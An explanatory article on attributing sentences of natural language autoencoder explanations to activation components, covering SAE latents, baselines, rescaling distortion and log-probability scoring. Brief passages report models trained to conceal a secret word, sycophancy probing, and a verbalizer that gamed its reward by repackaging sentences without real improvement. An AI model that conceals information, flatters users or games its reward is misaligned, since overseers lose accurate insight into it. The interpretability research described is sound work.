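# Attributing parts of a generated explanation to activation components with occlusion and Shapley values

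## How activations are turned into written explanations

Attribution methods divide responsibility for a neural network's output among the parts of its input. The simplest, occlusion, removes one part and measures how much the output changes. Shapley values, from game theory, average that change over many combinations of the other parts. Researchers have long used both methods to find which pixels determined an image's label or which words determined how a film review was classified. More recently, language models have been used to generate written explanations of another model's internal state. These explanations are easy to read, but they don't show which part of the internal state led to which sentence. Attribution could supply that link, but applying it requires knowing what the internal state consists of and how the explanation is generated from it.

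### Activations and their parts

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and each of the model's layers adjusts that vector in turn. The vector for one token after one layer is called an activation. An activation has 768 numbers in the small model GPT-2, 2,304 in the Gemma model used in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), and 4,096 in that paper's Llama model.

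The numbers in an activation don't each stand for one thing, such as French or anger. A single neuron often responds in unrelated contexts, which researchers call polysemanticity. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) sets out a common hypothesis about the cause, called superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has numbers, so each feature gets a direction (a pattern across the whole list) and the directions overlap. If so, examining the numbers one by one is nearly useless, because every number belongs to many patterns at once.

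A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. In the form that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use, an encoder computes the weights and a decoder adds up the directions:

f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the activation, W, b and c are learned numbers, and σ sets weak values to zero. Each dᵢ is one learned direction, or latent, and fᵢ is its weight. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the number of latents with a non-zero weight. The SAEs that McDougall and colleagues released for Google's Gemma 3 models have dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents and are trained to keep only 10 to 150 active at a time.

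The sum never matches the activation exactly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore adds the leftover as a term of its own, e, so that

x = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + e

holds exactly. The leftover can be large. On that paper's prompts, SAEs for the model Gemma 2 2B left 6 per cent of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53 per cent at layer 22, near the end of the network. An attribution that ignored e at such a layer would leave out about half of what there is to attribute.

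Once the activation is written as a sum, we can remove a part of it by subtracting that part's term, fᵢdᵢ. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* does this to test which latents affect a model's behaviour. The latents don't come with descriptions, so a person or another model still has to look at the texts that activate each one and name it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a name can pass the usual tests while capturing only something correlated with what the latent does.

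### The natural language autoencoder

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation directly in prose, without using a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at the AI company Anthropic and introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses three models that start from the same language model. The target model is the one under study, and its weights stay fixed. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation and generates a written explanation. The activation reconstructor (AR) receives only that explanation and predicts the original activation. If the prediction is close to the original, the explanation must have carried much of the information in the activation.

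The target model processes some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token and one layer, which is about two-thirds of the way through the network in most of their NLAs for Claude models. They then scale h to a fixed length. The 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer works adequately. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector and contains a special placeholder token. A language model normally looks up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each token in its input. At the placeholder, the scaled activation replaces the embedding. The verbalizer then generates its explanation token by token, like any other language model.

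The scaling discards the length of h, so the verbalizer receives only its direction. After a part is subtracted from h, the same scaling stretches or shrinks all the remaining parts. The verbalizer samples its words according to their probabilities, so the same activation yields different explanations on different runs.

The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer h came from. It processes the explanation inside a fixed prompt of its own. A learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a vector) turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction, ĥ. The loss that training minimises is the average squared distance between original and reconstruction, over many activations and many sampled explanations:

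L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report this as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 30 per cent of what the constant guess gives. FVE describes a whole collection of activations; for a single explanation, the corresponding quantity is its own squared error.

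Plain copies of the target model can't do these jobs. Ordinary training never puts a mid-network activation in place of an embedding, so the untrained verbalizer produces nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to there. The prompt asks for the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next, the last of them about the final token. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Claude works from the text alone, so the summaries are guesses about the activation, but training on them brings FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4.

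After the warm start, training no longer uses summaries. The verbalizer samples a group of explanations for each activation, and each explanation receives the reward −‖h − ĥ‖². *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), which reran the recipe, used groups of eight. The update makes explanations with higher rewards than the rest of their group more likely. This step requires reinforcement learning because the error signal can't pass backwards through sampled words as it would through ordinary layers. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to predict the true activations from the sampled explanations. A Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty keeps the verbalizer's word probabilities close to those it had after the warm start.

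The NLAs in the original paper reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* retrained an NLA on the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B with a fifth of the documents and reached 0.70. Converting activations to text and back therefore loses 20 to 40% of the variance, and an explanation may well omit some parts of its activation entirely.

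The loss does not require explanations to be readable or true. In early runs without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbalizers begin producing garbled text while FVE kept rising. The warm start and the penalty keep the text in English, but Šekrst and Geld argue that even good English may identify an activation without describing it correctly.

Later designs give the verbalizer more input. Bazzani and Mossing feed it activations from 28 layers, plus a pooled vector from earlier tokens, but still reconstruct only layer 24. An attribution for their version would have to consider parts of many vectors, so the single-vector NLA is the easier place to start.

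Activation oracles are another way of turning activations into words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about one or more activations, such as whether a text is positive in tone. The training examples have known answers and include questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and prediction of the words before or after the activation. A researcher can ask directly about a property of interest, but the question also gives the oracle a cue it could use to guess the answer. The bigger difference for attribution is that an oracle has no reconstructor to turn its text back into an activation. A researcher can still remove parts of the activation and see how the answer changes.

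### One explanation and its missing link

Bazzani and Mossing print an explanation from their baseline NLA for the model Qwen3-8B. The source text announces a university event and breaks off at "the Korean Language Program would like to raise awareness of". From the activation at that point the verbalizer generated three paragraphs. Shortened, they are:

1. "UC Berkeley student organization presentation in US, promoting Korean language club" …
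2. "Presentation description advocating promotional goals" … "positive outreach for Korean Club" … "recognition of Korean community at Loyola" …
3. "Final token 'the awareness of'" … "expecting Korean culture, Korean language learning" …

This layout is typical of the openly released NLAs. *Some observations about NLA explanations* describes the same three parts in almost all the explanations its author read from a Gemma 3 12B verbalizer: the kind of document, a quotation from nearby text, and the final token. The layout probably comes from the warm-start prompt, which asks for a list of features ending with the last token.

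The second paragraph, which is also the second sentence, is partly right, since the passage does promote Korean studies at a university. But "Loyola" seems to be invented, because the university named in the passage is Cornell. An SAE might show a hundred active latents at that token. Perhaps the sentence came mostly from one latent for announcements and another for Korean topics. Perhaps "Loyola" came from a latent for American colleges in general, and the verbalizer supplied a particular name. Or perhaps nothing in the activation led to "Loyola", and words like it just tend to follow the first paragraph. These are all guesses, and the explanation alone doesn't let us choose between them.

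Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their verbalizer a black box and list as a limitation that one can't tell which part of an activation led to an explanation. They worry most that the verbalizer could make its own inferences and describe structure that the activation doesn't contain.

Simpler tools are free of the problem. A linear probe, for example, scores an activation by taking its product with a fixed vector w. Since the activation is a sum, the score is a sum too:

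w·x = w·c + f₁(w·d₁) + … + fₘ(w·dₘ) + w·e

Each latent's contribution can be read directly. A verbalizer passes the vector through many non-linear layers, so its output doesn't split into separate contributions in this way. It also generates each word based on the words before it, so an explanation's second sentence depends on the activation both directly and through the first sentence.

Giving the verbalizer only one part of an activation can produce meaningful text, but this doesn't show what that part contributed to a particular sentence when many other parts were present. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, fed the verbalizer individual SAE latents and sometimes got a sensible description that matched the texts that activate the latent. They stress that the trial was unscientific and that they don't know why it works. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026),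 in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, fed verbalizers the difference between the activations of a model trained to conceal a secret word and those of the original model. For most of the models they tried, the generated text revealed the secret word.

### Removing parts from either end

To find that out, one has to remove the part and leave the others where they are. An NLA allows this at both ends.

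In the first direction, we subtract component i from the activation, pass the remainder to the verbalizer, and measure how much support the original segment j loses. A segment is a piece of the explanation, such as a sentence. If the sentence about the Korean Club becomes far less probable when the latent for Korean topics is removed, we attribute the sentence partly to that latent.

The second direction starts from the text. Delete segment j, pass the shortened explanation to the reconstructor, and see how the reconstruction moves. The movement is itself a vector,

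Δⱼ = AR(z) − AR(z without segment j)

where z is the full explanation, so one can ask how much of it lies along the direction dᵢ. If deleting the Korean Club sentence takes away most of the reconstruction's "Korean" direction, the sentence was carrying that component.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained a vector of the same kind by editing text instead of deleting it. Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet that it would normally end with "rabbit". They took the explanation of its activation at the line break, changed the rabbit words to mouse words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. They then added the scaled difference to the model's own activation. The steering worked roughly half the time, and when it was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. At least in this case, a direction that the reconstructor derives from wording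 can be one that the target model uses.

Results from either direction can fill an attribution matrix, with one row for each component of the activation and one column for each segment of the explanation. The cell in row i and column j holds the strength of the link between that component and that segment. With a hundred active latents, the leftover e and three paragraphs, the matrix has 303 cells. The two directions can give different values because the first tests the verbalizer and the second tests the reconstructor. For example, a latent may be essential to a sentence from which the reconstructor recovers nothing, or the reconstructor may depend on a phrase that the verbalizer would have produced anyway.

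Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from NLA explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) made the same measurement after replacing claims with false alternatives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLA explanations with the SAE features active at the same point and found that the two generally agree. But a latent and a sentence can share a topic without one having produced the other. No published study appears to have used removal to fill in a whole matrix of an activation's latents against the sentences of its explanation.

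## Choosing the segments, the components and the score

To fill in such a matrix, researchers must decide what its columns and rows are, what replaces a removed part, and how to measure a change in a text. Any of these choices can change which latent appears to be behind which sentence. Researchers often leave them implicit, according to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), which examines removal experiments on a vision model.

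### Cutting the explanation into segments

The columns can be tokens, sentences, paragraphs or claims. Tokens need no judgement about boundaries, but a thirty-token sentence then takes up thirty columns, many of them for common words like "the". Paragraphs are easy to find and have distinct roles in NLA explanations, so they are a good starting point. Sentences are finer, but one sentence can still make several claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) quotes an explanation of a text about a performer called Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. One sentence of the explanation gives three different real names, all false. A score for the whole sentence wouldn't show whether the activation led to the general idea of a real name, to one of the invented names, or to both.

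Claims are the segments closest to what a reader wants to check, and another language model can list them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for this, and Lek and colleagues used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But two claims may share words, and some words belong to no claim, so changing one claim can alter nearby ones. When Dingeto had two models rewrite single claims, one model changed only the intended claim in 68.4 per cent of its edits, and the other in 99.3 per cent. Most of the faulty edits also rewrote surrounding text, which inflated the apparent importance of claims about sevenfold.

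Even a simple count depends on whether the unit is a claim or a token. In the NLA that Lek and colleagues trained for Gemma 3 12B, 77.8 per cent of the claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it, but those claims covered only 44.2 per cent of the tokens.

Splitting or merging segments changes attribution scores too. Suppose that removing one latent lowers the log-probability of three sentences by these amounts:

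| Segment | Tokens | Total loss | Loss per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 30 | 3 | 0.1 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| A and B merged | 40 | 8 | 0.2 |

Sentence A ranks first by both total loss and loss per token. If we merge it with B, the merged segment ranks first by total loss, but C ranks first per token. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) developed MExGen, which attributes a generated text to parts of the prompt. When they test its rankings, they divide each score by the number of tokens, which favours short segments.

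Segments can also repeat each other, which complicates scoring them by deletion. Suppose the reconstruction's squared error is 0.30 for the full explanation, 0.32 without either one of two sentences about Korean culture, and 0.50 without both. Each sentence scores 0.02 on its own, but the two score 0.20 if we merge them into one segment. If we instead split a claim into two halves that are useless without each other, each half gets the whole claim's score, so the total doubles. Shapley values divide the credit more sensibly in both cases, but we still have to choose the segments. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) make this point about images in *MorphoSHAP*, where changing the unit from pixels to shapes changes the explanation.

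A model trained on segment scores can raise them by changing how it groups claims into segments. Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for clauses that the reconstruction depended on. The verbalizer mostly merged and repackaged its sentences, so the reward rose but an independent check of individual claims found no improvement. It's therefore safest to choose the segments before computing any scores, and to repeat the analysis at a second level of detail. MExGen similarly scores large segments first and then splits only the highest-scoring ones, which also saves computation.

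### Cutting the activation into components

Whatever the rows are, we can write the activation as a sum, as with SAE latents:

h = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + e

where b is the constant, e is the remainder, and aᵢ is the amount of direction dᵢ in this activation.

SAE latents are attractive components because there are few to test and many have a recognisable topic. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe them one at a time. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims in NLA explanations are often more specific than the concepts that SAE latents capture. A claim about a Korean language programme may therefore depend on several latents, or on something that no latent covers.

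Latents also aren't unique. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for a simplified case in which every activation lies along one line, v. Infinitely many SAEs reconstruct these activations perfectly, and two of them can use almost unrelated directions. In one construction, u is a direction at right angles to v, and two latents lie on either side of v at an angle θ:

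d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

v = (d₊ + d₋) / (2 cos θ)

At θ = 80°, each latent has a weight of 2.88, although the activation v has a length of 1. Subtracting the first latent's term leaves 0.5v − 2.84u, which points mostly along u, a direction absent from the original activation. A verbalizer given this vector would describe something the removal created. Real activations vary in many directions, and some SAEs penalise large weights, so cases this extreme should be rare. Still, an attribution is more convincing if it holds for two separately trained SAEs.

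Principal components are the directions along which a large collection of activations varies most. They are at right angles to each other, so removing one doesn't change the amounts of the others, and a full set accounts for the whole activation. They are harder to interpret, because the same directions are used for every text and each one can mix many topics.

Probe directions are useful for testing a specific hypothesis. To find out whether a sentence depends on the activation's Korean content, we can train a linear classifier to detect Korean topics, then use its direction as one component and the rest of the activation as the other. This method only covers properties that someone thought to test, and it can mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which replacing the contents of a few directions changed a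 model's behaviour through a dormant pathway instead of the one that normally carries the feature.

Single coordinates need no training, but superposition makes them hard to interpret. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) expected SAE latents to give more stable attributions than coordinates, and tested this on a language model that detects Alzheimer's disease. With a gradient-based method, their measure of instability for the patients was almost the same for coordinates (5.61) and latents (5.63). When an additional network trained partly on that measure produced the attributions, instability was much lower for latents (1.62) than for coordinates (5.05). The best reason to use latents is therefore that they are easier to interpret than coordinates.

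All these components are directions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a verbalizer may also use information that the activation stores non-linearly. Removing one direction at a time might not isolate that information.

Sometimes the target model itself produces the explanation, by stating its reasoning as it works towards an answer. There is then no single activation to take apart, and the components are the model's attention heads (units that move information between tokens), whole layers, or features within layers. Removing one means running the model again without it, which can affect the text by many routes because each head acts at every token and feeds all later layers. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by about 41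 per cent, while removing five random heads lowered it by 6 per cent. These results measure the effect on answers, so attributing the stated reasoning to the heads would require scoring the reasoning text.

### The part that no component explains

How e is treated matters because it can account for half of an activation's variance. One option is to give e its own row, so that the parts add up to the whole activation. A high score for e then shows that a sentence depends on something the SAE missed.

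Another option is to keep e in place in every test. Prabhakaran and colleagues do this with images, leaving the pixels outside all their shapes visible. One-at-a-time removal gives the latents the same scores under both options, because e stays in place whenever we remove a latent. Shapley values differ between the options, because they also average over combinations without e when e has its own row. Always keeping e can hide a link between latents and a sentence. If e contains part of the activation's Korean content, a sentence about Korea may survive the removal of every Korean latent.

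If we drop e altogether, we explain the SAE's reconstruction instead of the activation. The verbalizer may describe the two differently, so we'd first have to check that the original explanation is still probable given the reconstruction. It may not be, since *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which removing these remainders severely disrupted the target model.

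The review reports that the same contexts produce high errors in dictionaries of different sizes, so the remainder isn't just noise. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) splits the remainder into linear structure that an SAE failed to learn and a non-linear part. For the model Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained on clinical text left smaller remainders with less linear structure than general-purpose SAEs did. A specialised SAE can therefore move some of e into named rows.

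### What to put in place of a removed part

Subtracting aᵢdᵢ sets the amount of a component to zero. To put another value rᵢ in its place, we change the activation to

h′ = h − (aᵢ − rᵢ)dᵢ

and rᵢ is called the baseline.

Zero is a natural baseline for an SAE latent, which is inactive for most tokens. For an attention head or a single coordinate, zero may rarely occur. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current text. A zero baseline removes both, while an average baseline removes only the deviation. If a component is large for every text, its score under a zero baseline therefore includes its role in keeping the model working at all, while its score under an average baseline reflects only what is particular to this text.

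Average baselines work less well for sparse latents. A latent that equals 10 for 2 per cent of tokens and 0 for the rest has an average of 0.2, a value it never takes. A resampled baseline avoids this by using the component's value from another, randomly chosen text. However, that value may not fit the rest of the activation, and the result depends on which text is chosen, so one has to average over many texts.

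The choice of baseline matters more for some models than for others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the units that respond most to grammar and compared the drops in accuracy under zero and average baselines. The correlation between the two sets of drops was 0.988 or higher for five model families whose average activations are close to zero. It was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. In the GSM8K experiment, the loss was 41 per cent with zero and 36 per cent with the average, a difference within the variation between runs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed heads from GPT-2 small one at a time to find backup heads, which take over when a model's main heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the resulting ranking scored 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with the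 average.

The replacement value can also come from a text that differs in one respect, such as the same announcement for a Japanese language programme. This narrows the question to why the explanation mentions Korean instead of Japanese. Components whose activations are the same in both texts get no score. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared pairs of inputs in this way, and between 10,700 and 31,100 of about 426,000 latents across the network could receive a score for a given example.

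Any baseline can produce a vector unlike those the verbalizer received in training. The verbalizer may still generate fluent text, so the reader may not notice the problem, and a sentence may become less probable just because the input was strange. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to zero and average baselines and prefers values from matched texts. Verbalizers can handle some unfamiliar inputs, since those of Blasi Núñez and colleagues revealed secret words from differences between activations, but this doesn't show that an activation with half its latents missing is safe to use.

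The reconstructor has the same problem with unfamiliar texts, such as an explanation without its usual last paragraph. Filling the gap with other plausible words may not help. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this for prompts, using the language model BERT to supply the words, and found no measurable benefit over leaving the segment out.

### How rescaling enlarges the parts that remain

NLAs add a distortion because they scale every activation to a fixed length. For example, the activation h = (3, 4), whose two components are at right angles, has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the first component leaves (0, 4), which scales to (0, 1). The second component has grown by 25 per cent, from 0.8 to 1, although we only removed the first. If we subtract the second component instead, the first grows by 67 per cent, from 0.6 to 1.

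A sentence that depends on the second component may therefore become more probable when we remove the first. The first component would get a negative score, as if it directly made the sentence less probable, although it only took up part of a fixed length.

For components at right angles, if the removed part holds a share p of the squared length, the others grow by a factor of

1 / √(1 − p)

Removing a latent with 1 per cent of the squared length and rescaling enlarges the rest by 0.5 per cent, so the distortion is small for most single removals. It is much larger for Shapley values, which are also computed from combinations with most parts missing. If 10 per cent of the squared length remains, rescaling enlarges everything left more than threefold, including the constant b and the remainder e. When directions aren't at right angles, a removal can also lengthen the vector, and rescaling then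 shrinks the other parts. In the example with two latents at 80°, subtracting one leaves 0.5v, which rescaling reduces to 0.17v.

We could divide by the original length instead of the new one, so that (0, 4) becomes (0, 0.8). The second component then keeps its size, but the verbalizer receives a shorter vector than any in its training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the verbalizer is sensitive to scale. An average or resampled baseline reduces the problem when it leaves the length nearly unchanged. We could also remove an unrelated component of the same size and measure how far the sentence's score moves, which gives a rough estimate of how much of the effect comes from rescaling.

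### Turning text into a number

The reconstructor returns a vector, so its squared error can serve directly as a score. The verbalizer returns text, and there are several ways to turn a change in text into a number.

The first is to keep the original explanation fixed and compute how probable it is given the altered activation. For a segment of ℓ tokens, the score is

S(h′) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, h′)

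where yₜ is a token of the segment and the sum runs over all ℓ of them. If removing a latent lowers this average from −1.0 to −1.3 for a twenty-token sentence, the sentence has become e⁶, or about 400, times less probable. The calculation involves no random sampling and can detect changes too small to alter the generated words. However, it penalises a change of wording even if the meaning stays the same. The earlier words also stay in place, so once the first paragraph has mentioned a Korean language club, "Korean" is likely in the second whatever the activation contains. The score leaves out any influence that a latent has through those earlier words. It also requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that a list of the likeliest tokens may not be enough, because a removal can make the original words very improbable.

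Alternatively, we can have the verbalizer generate a new explanation from h′ and measure how similar it is to the original. This score includes effects that pass through earlier words, and it works even when a model returns only text. But two explanations of the same unaltered activation already differ, so only a larger difference is evidence that changing the activation had an effect. The new explanation may also have no sentence that corresponds to the original segment, so we have to compare the segment with the whole new explanation.

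A third model can also judge whether the new explanation still makes a particular claim, such as that the passage concerns Korea. A yes-or-no answer can't show small changes. For a finer measure, Lek and colleagues evaluate NLAs by having a judge answer a two-option question from the explanation alone, and they score the log-probability it gives to the correct answer. They ask each question with the options in both orders, because judges can favour one letter, and record the score without any explanation to see how much the judge could guess. For attribution, we could compare this score before and after a removal. The judge can still make mistakes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that theirs put some claims in the wrong category.

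Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared six scoring rules, although they were attributing summaries and answers to parts of a prompt instead of an activation. One was the average log-probability above. The other five compare the new text with the original:

- the similarity of sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a sentence's meaning
- BERTScore, which matches the words of the two texts using vectors that reflect their context
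- BARTScore, the probability that another model gives the original text when it receives the new one
- SUMM, a close relative of BARTScore that uses a summarisation model
- the log-odds, according to another model, that one text entails the other.

One test used each scoring rule to rank the parts of 1,000 news articles by their importance to a summary. Rankings from BERTScore and sentence embeddings had a correlation of 0.91. Those from BARTScore and SUMM had a correlation of 0.95, but both rules used the same underlying model. Rankings from log-probability had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with the other five, and of 0.44 to 0.47 in a question-answering test with another model. Switching from log-probability to a score that compares texts can therefore change which parts appear to matter.

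To compare the rankings, they removed the top-ranked parts and measured the effect with three of the rules in turn. A ranking generally did best when tested with the rule that had produced it, but rankings from log-probability did well on all three measures. They therefore recommend log-probability where it is available, and found that BERTScore comes closest to it where it isn't.

In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57 per cent thought BERTScore's attributions explained the summary better, against 35 per cent for log-probability. The participants judged highlighted articles by eye, and the authors caution that the survey measures perception. The removal tests are better evidence of what influenced the text. The probabilities are available for openly released NLAs, so log-probability is the obvious first choice. Regenerated explanations can then show whether a large drop came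 from lost content or only from different wording.

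## Removing activation components and rescoring the explanation

With log-probability as the score, we can fill in the attribution matrix from the activation's side in four steps:

1. Sample one explanation from the complete activation h and save its tokens.
2. Run the verbalizer over the saved text with h in the placeholder, and record the log-probability of every token.
3. Subtract component i from h, rescale the result to the usual length, and run the verbalizer over the same text again.
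4. For each segment, add up how far the log-probabilities of its tokens have fallen.

The score for component i and segment j is then

Aᵢⱼ = Σ [log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, h) − log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, h₋ᵢ)]

where h₋ᵢ is the rescaled activation without component i, and the sum runs over the tokens of segment j. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means that the segment has become half as probable, and a score of 2.3 means that it has become a tenth as probable.

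We use totals here instead of averages per token because totals add up. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. The scores in row i therefore sum to the fall for the whole explanation z:

Aᵢ₁ + Aᵢ₂ + … = log p(z | h) − log p(z | h₋ᵢ)

### Why the text stays fixed

A language model can compute the probability of every token in an existing explanation in one pass, because each position draws only on the positions before it and the model predicts the next token at every position at once. Generating the explanation takes one pass per token, since each new token becomes part of the input for the next. For an activation with a hundred latents and a leftover e, 102 passes fill all 303 cells: one with the complete activation and one for each removal. Moving from paragraphs to sentences takes no further passes, since we only regroup the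 same token scores.

Writing a new explanation after each removal would add sampling noise, which rescoring a fixed explanation avoids. Suppose that 80 per cent of the explanations of h mention Korea, and that removing a latent lowers this to 60 per cent. If we sample four explanations of each activation, the standard error of the difference is about 32 percentage points, which is larger than the 20-point effect. Reducing it to 10 points takes forty explanations of each activation.

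A change in the activations can also shift the output probabilities without changing the generated text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked an activation oracle yes-or-no questions about sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer that the user wants. The oracle was right half the time, no better than chance, because it usually answered "No". But comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83 per cent of the time.

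A fixed text has a drawback, because the scores describe only one sampled explanation. "Loyola" may appear in one explanation of our Korean announcement and not in the next nine. When Bauer and colleagues had an oracle name a secret word, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. They also sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. That left 19.4 per cent of the items, with 94.3 per cent of the answers correct. Repeating an attribution on several explanations of the same activation is therefore worthwhile, and a link that recurs deserves more trust.

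### What the earlier text hides

The formula keeps the earlier text in place, so once the first paragraph has mentioned a "Korean language club", "Korean Club" stays likely in the second. Removing the latent for Korean topics then barely changes the second paragraph's score, even though the verbalizer might never have mentioned Korea without that latent.

We can score each segment again without the earlier text, placing it directly after the explanation's opening tag, to see how much of a component's effect that text hides. The table gives made-up scores for four components of the Korean activation and the three paragraphs of its explanation. The first paragraph has only one column because nothing comes before it.

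| Component removed | Paragraph 1 | Paragraph 2, after 1 | Paragraph 2, alone | Paragraph 3, after 1 and 2 | Paragraph 3, alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean topics | 6.0 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Universities | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Promotion | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Final phrase | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 7.4 |

Each column shows which components a paragraph depends on. With the earlier text in place, the second paragraph seems to come mainly from the promotion component (3.0), and Korean topics rank third (0.8). When we score the paragraph alone, Korean topics rank first. Removing them then makes the paragraph about 150 times less probable, compared with about two times less probable when the earlier text is in place. Both results are correct, because the paragraph's subject depends on the activation's Korean content, but that content adds little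 once the first paragraph has been written.

Each row shows which paragraphs a component affects. The Korean component appears to matter mostly for the first paragraph when paragraphs are scored with the earlier text, but all three depend on it when scored alone. Under either method, the final-phrase component affects almost nothing except the third paragraph, the kind of link that attribution can establish most clearly. The Korean scores with earlier text sum to 8.0, so removing that component makes the whole explanation about 3,000 times less probable. The scores in a column can't be summed this way because two components can duplicate or depend on each other, a problem that Shapley values address.

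Small differences in score mean less when the paragraph about the final token is scored alone. NLA explanations normally end with that paragraph, so it is improbable at the start of an explanation with any activation. Within a segment, earlier words can still make later ones easy to predict. In "expecting Korean culture, Korean language learning", the second "Korean" is easy to predict from the first, so nearly all of the component's effect falls on the first.

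A slower method avoids the unusual position. The verbalizer writes n new versions of the earlier paragraphs from the altered activation, and we score the original segment after each and average the probabilities:

p(segment j | h₋ᵢ) ≈ (1/n) Σ p(segment j | earlier text r, h₋ᵢ)

where r runs over the n versions. We do the same for h and compare the two. If the verbalizer stops mentioning Korea in the first paragraph when the latent is missing, the second paragraph's score now includes that effect. However, sampling noise returns, and a few versions that happen to resemble the original can dominate the average. This method is best kept for segments whose scores with and without the earlier text disagree.

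### Text that the verbalizer would write anyway

A segment may also survive every removal because it never depended on the activation. To check, we run the verbalizer over the same explanation with no activation at all and compute

Nⱼ = log p(segment j | earlier text, h) − log p(segment j | earlier text, no activation)

If Nⱼ is close to zero, the verbalizer would have been about as likely to write the segment after that text without the activation. We can't replace the activation with a vector of zeros, because it has no direction and can't be scaled to the usual length. We can instead leave the placeholder's ordinary embedding in place, although the verbalizer never received it there in training. We can also insert the average activation, although it still contains whatever all activations share. The result is more convincing if these two versions agree.

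The control also works on a single word. Suppose "Loyola" has a log-probability of −4.0 with the activation and −4.1 without it. The activation made the name only about 10 per cent more probable, so the verbalizer most likely produced it because the text required an American university at that point. If the log-probability without the activation were −9.0, something in the activation would have contributed, and the component scores could show what.

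*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an extreme case. Before training an NLA, the experimenters added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary used for the warm start. The verbalizer then appended it to every explanation, whatever the activation, so every component would score close to zero for that sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 iterations, or 12 per cent of that stage of training. The experimenters attribute this to the text's 150-token limit, because a constant sentence took up space without helping the reconstructor. A finished NLA's explanations are therefore unlikely to contain whole sentences like this, but they could still contain safe guesses such as a university's name.

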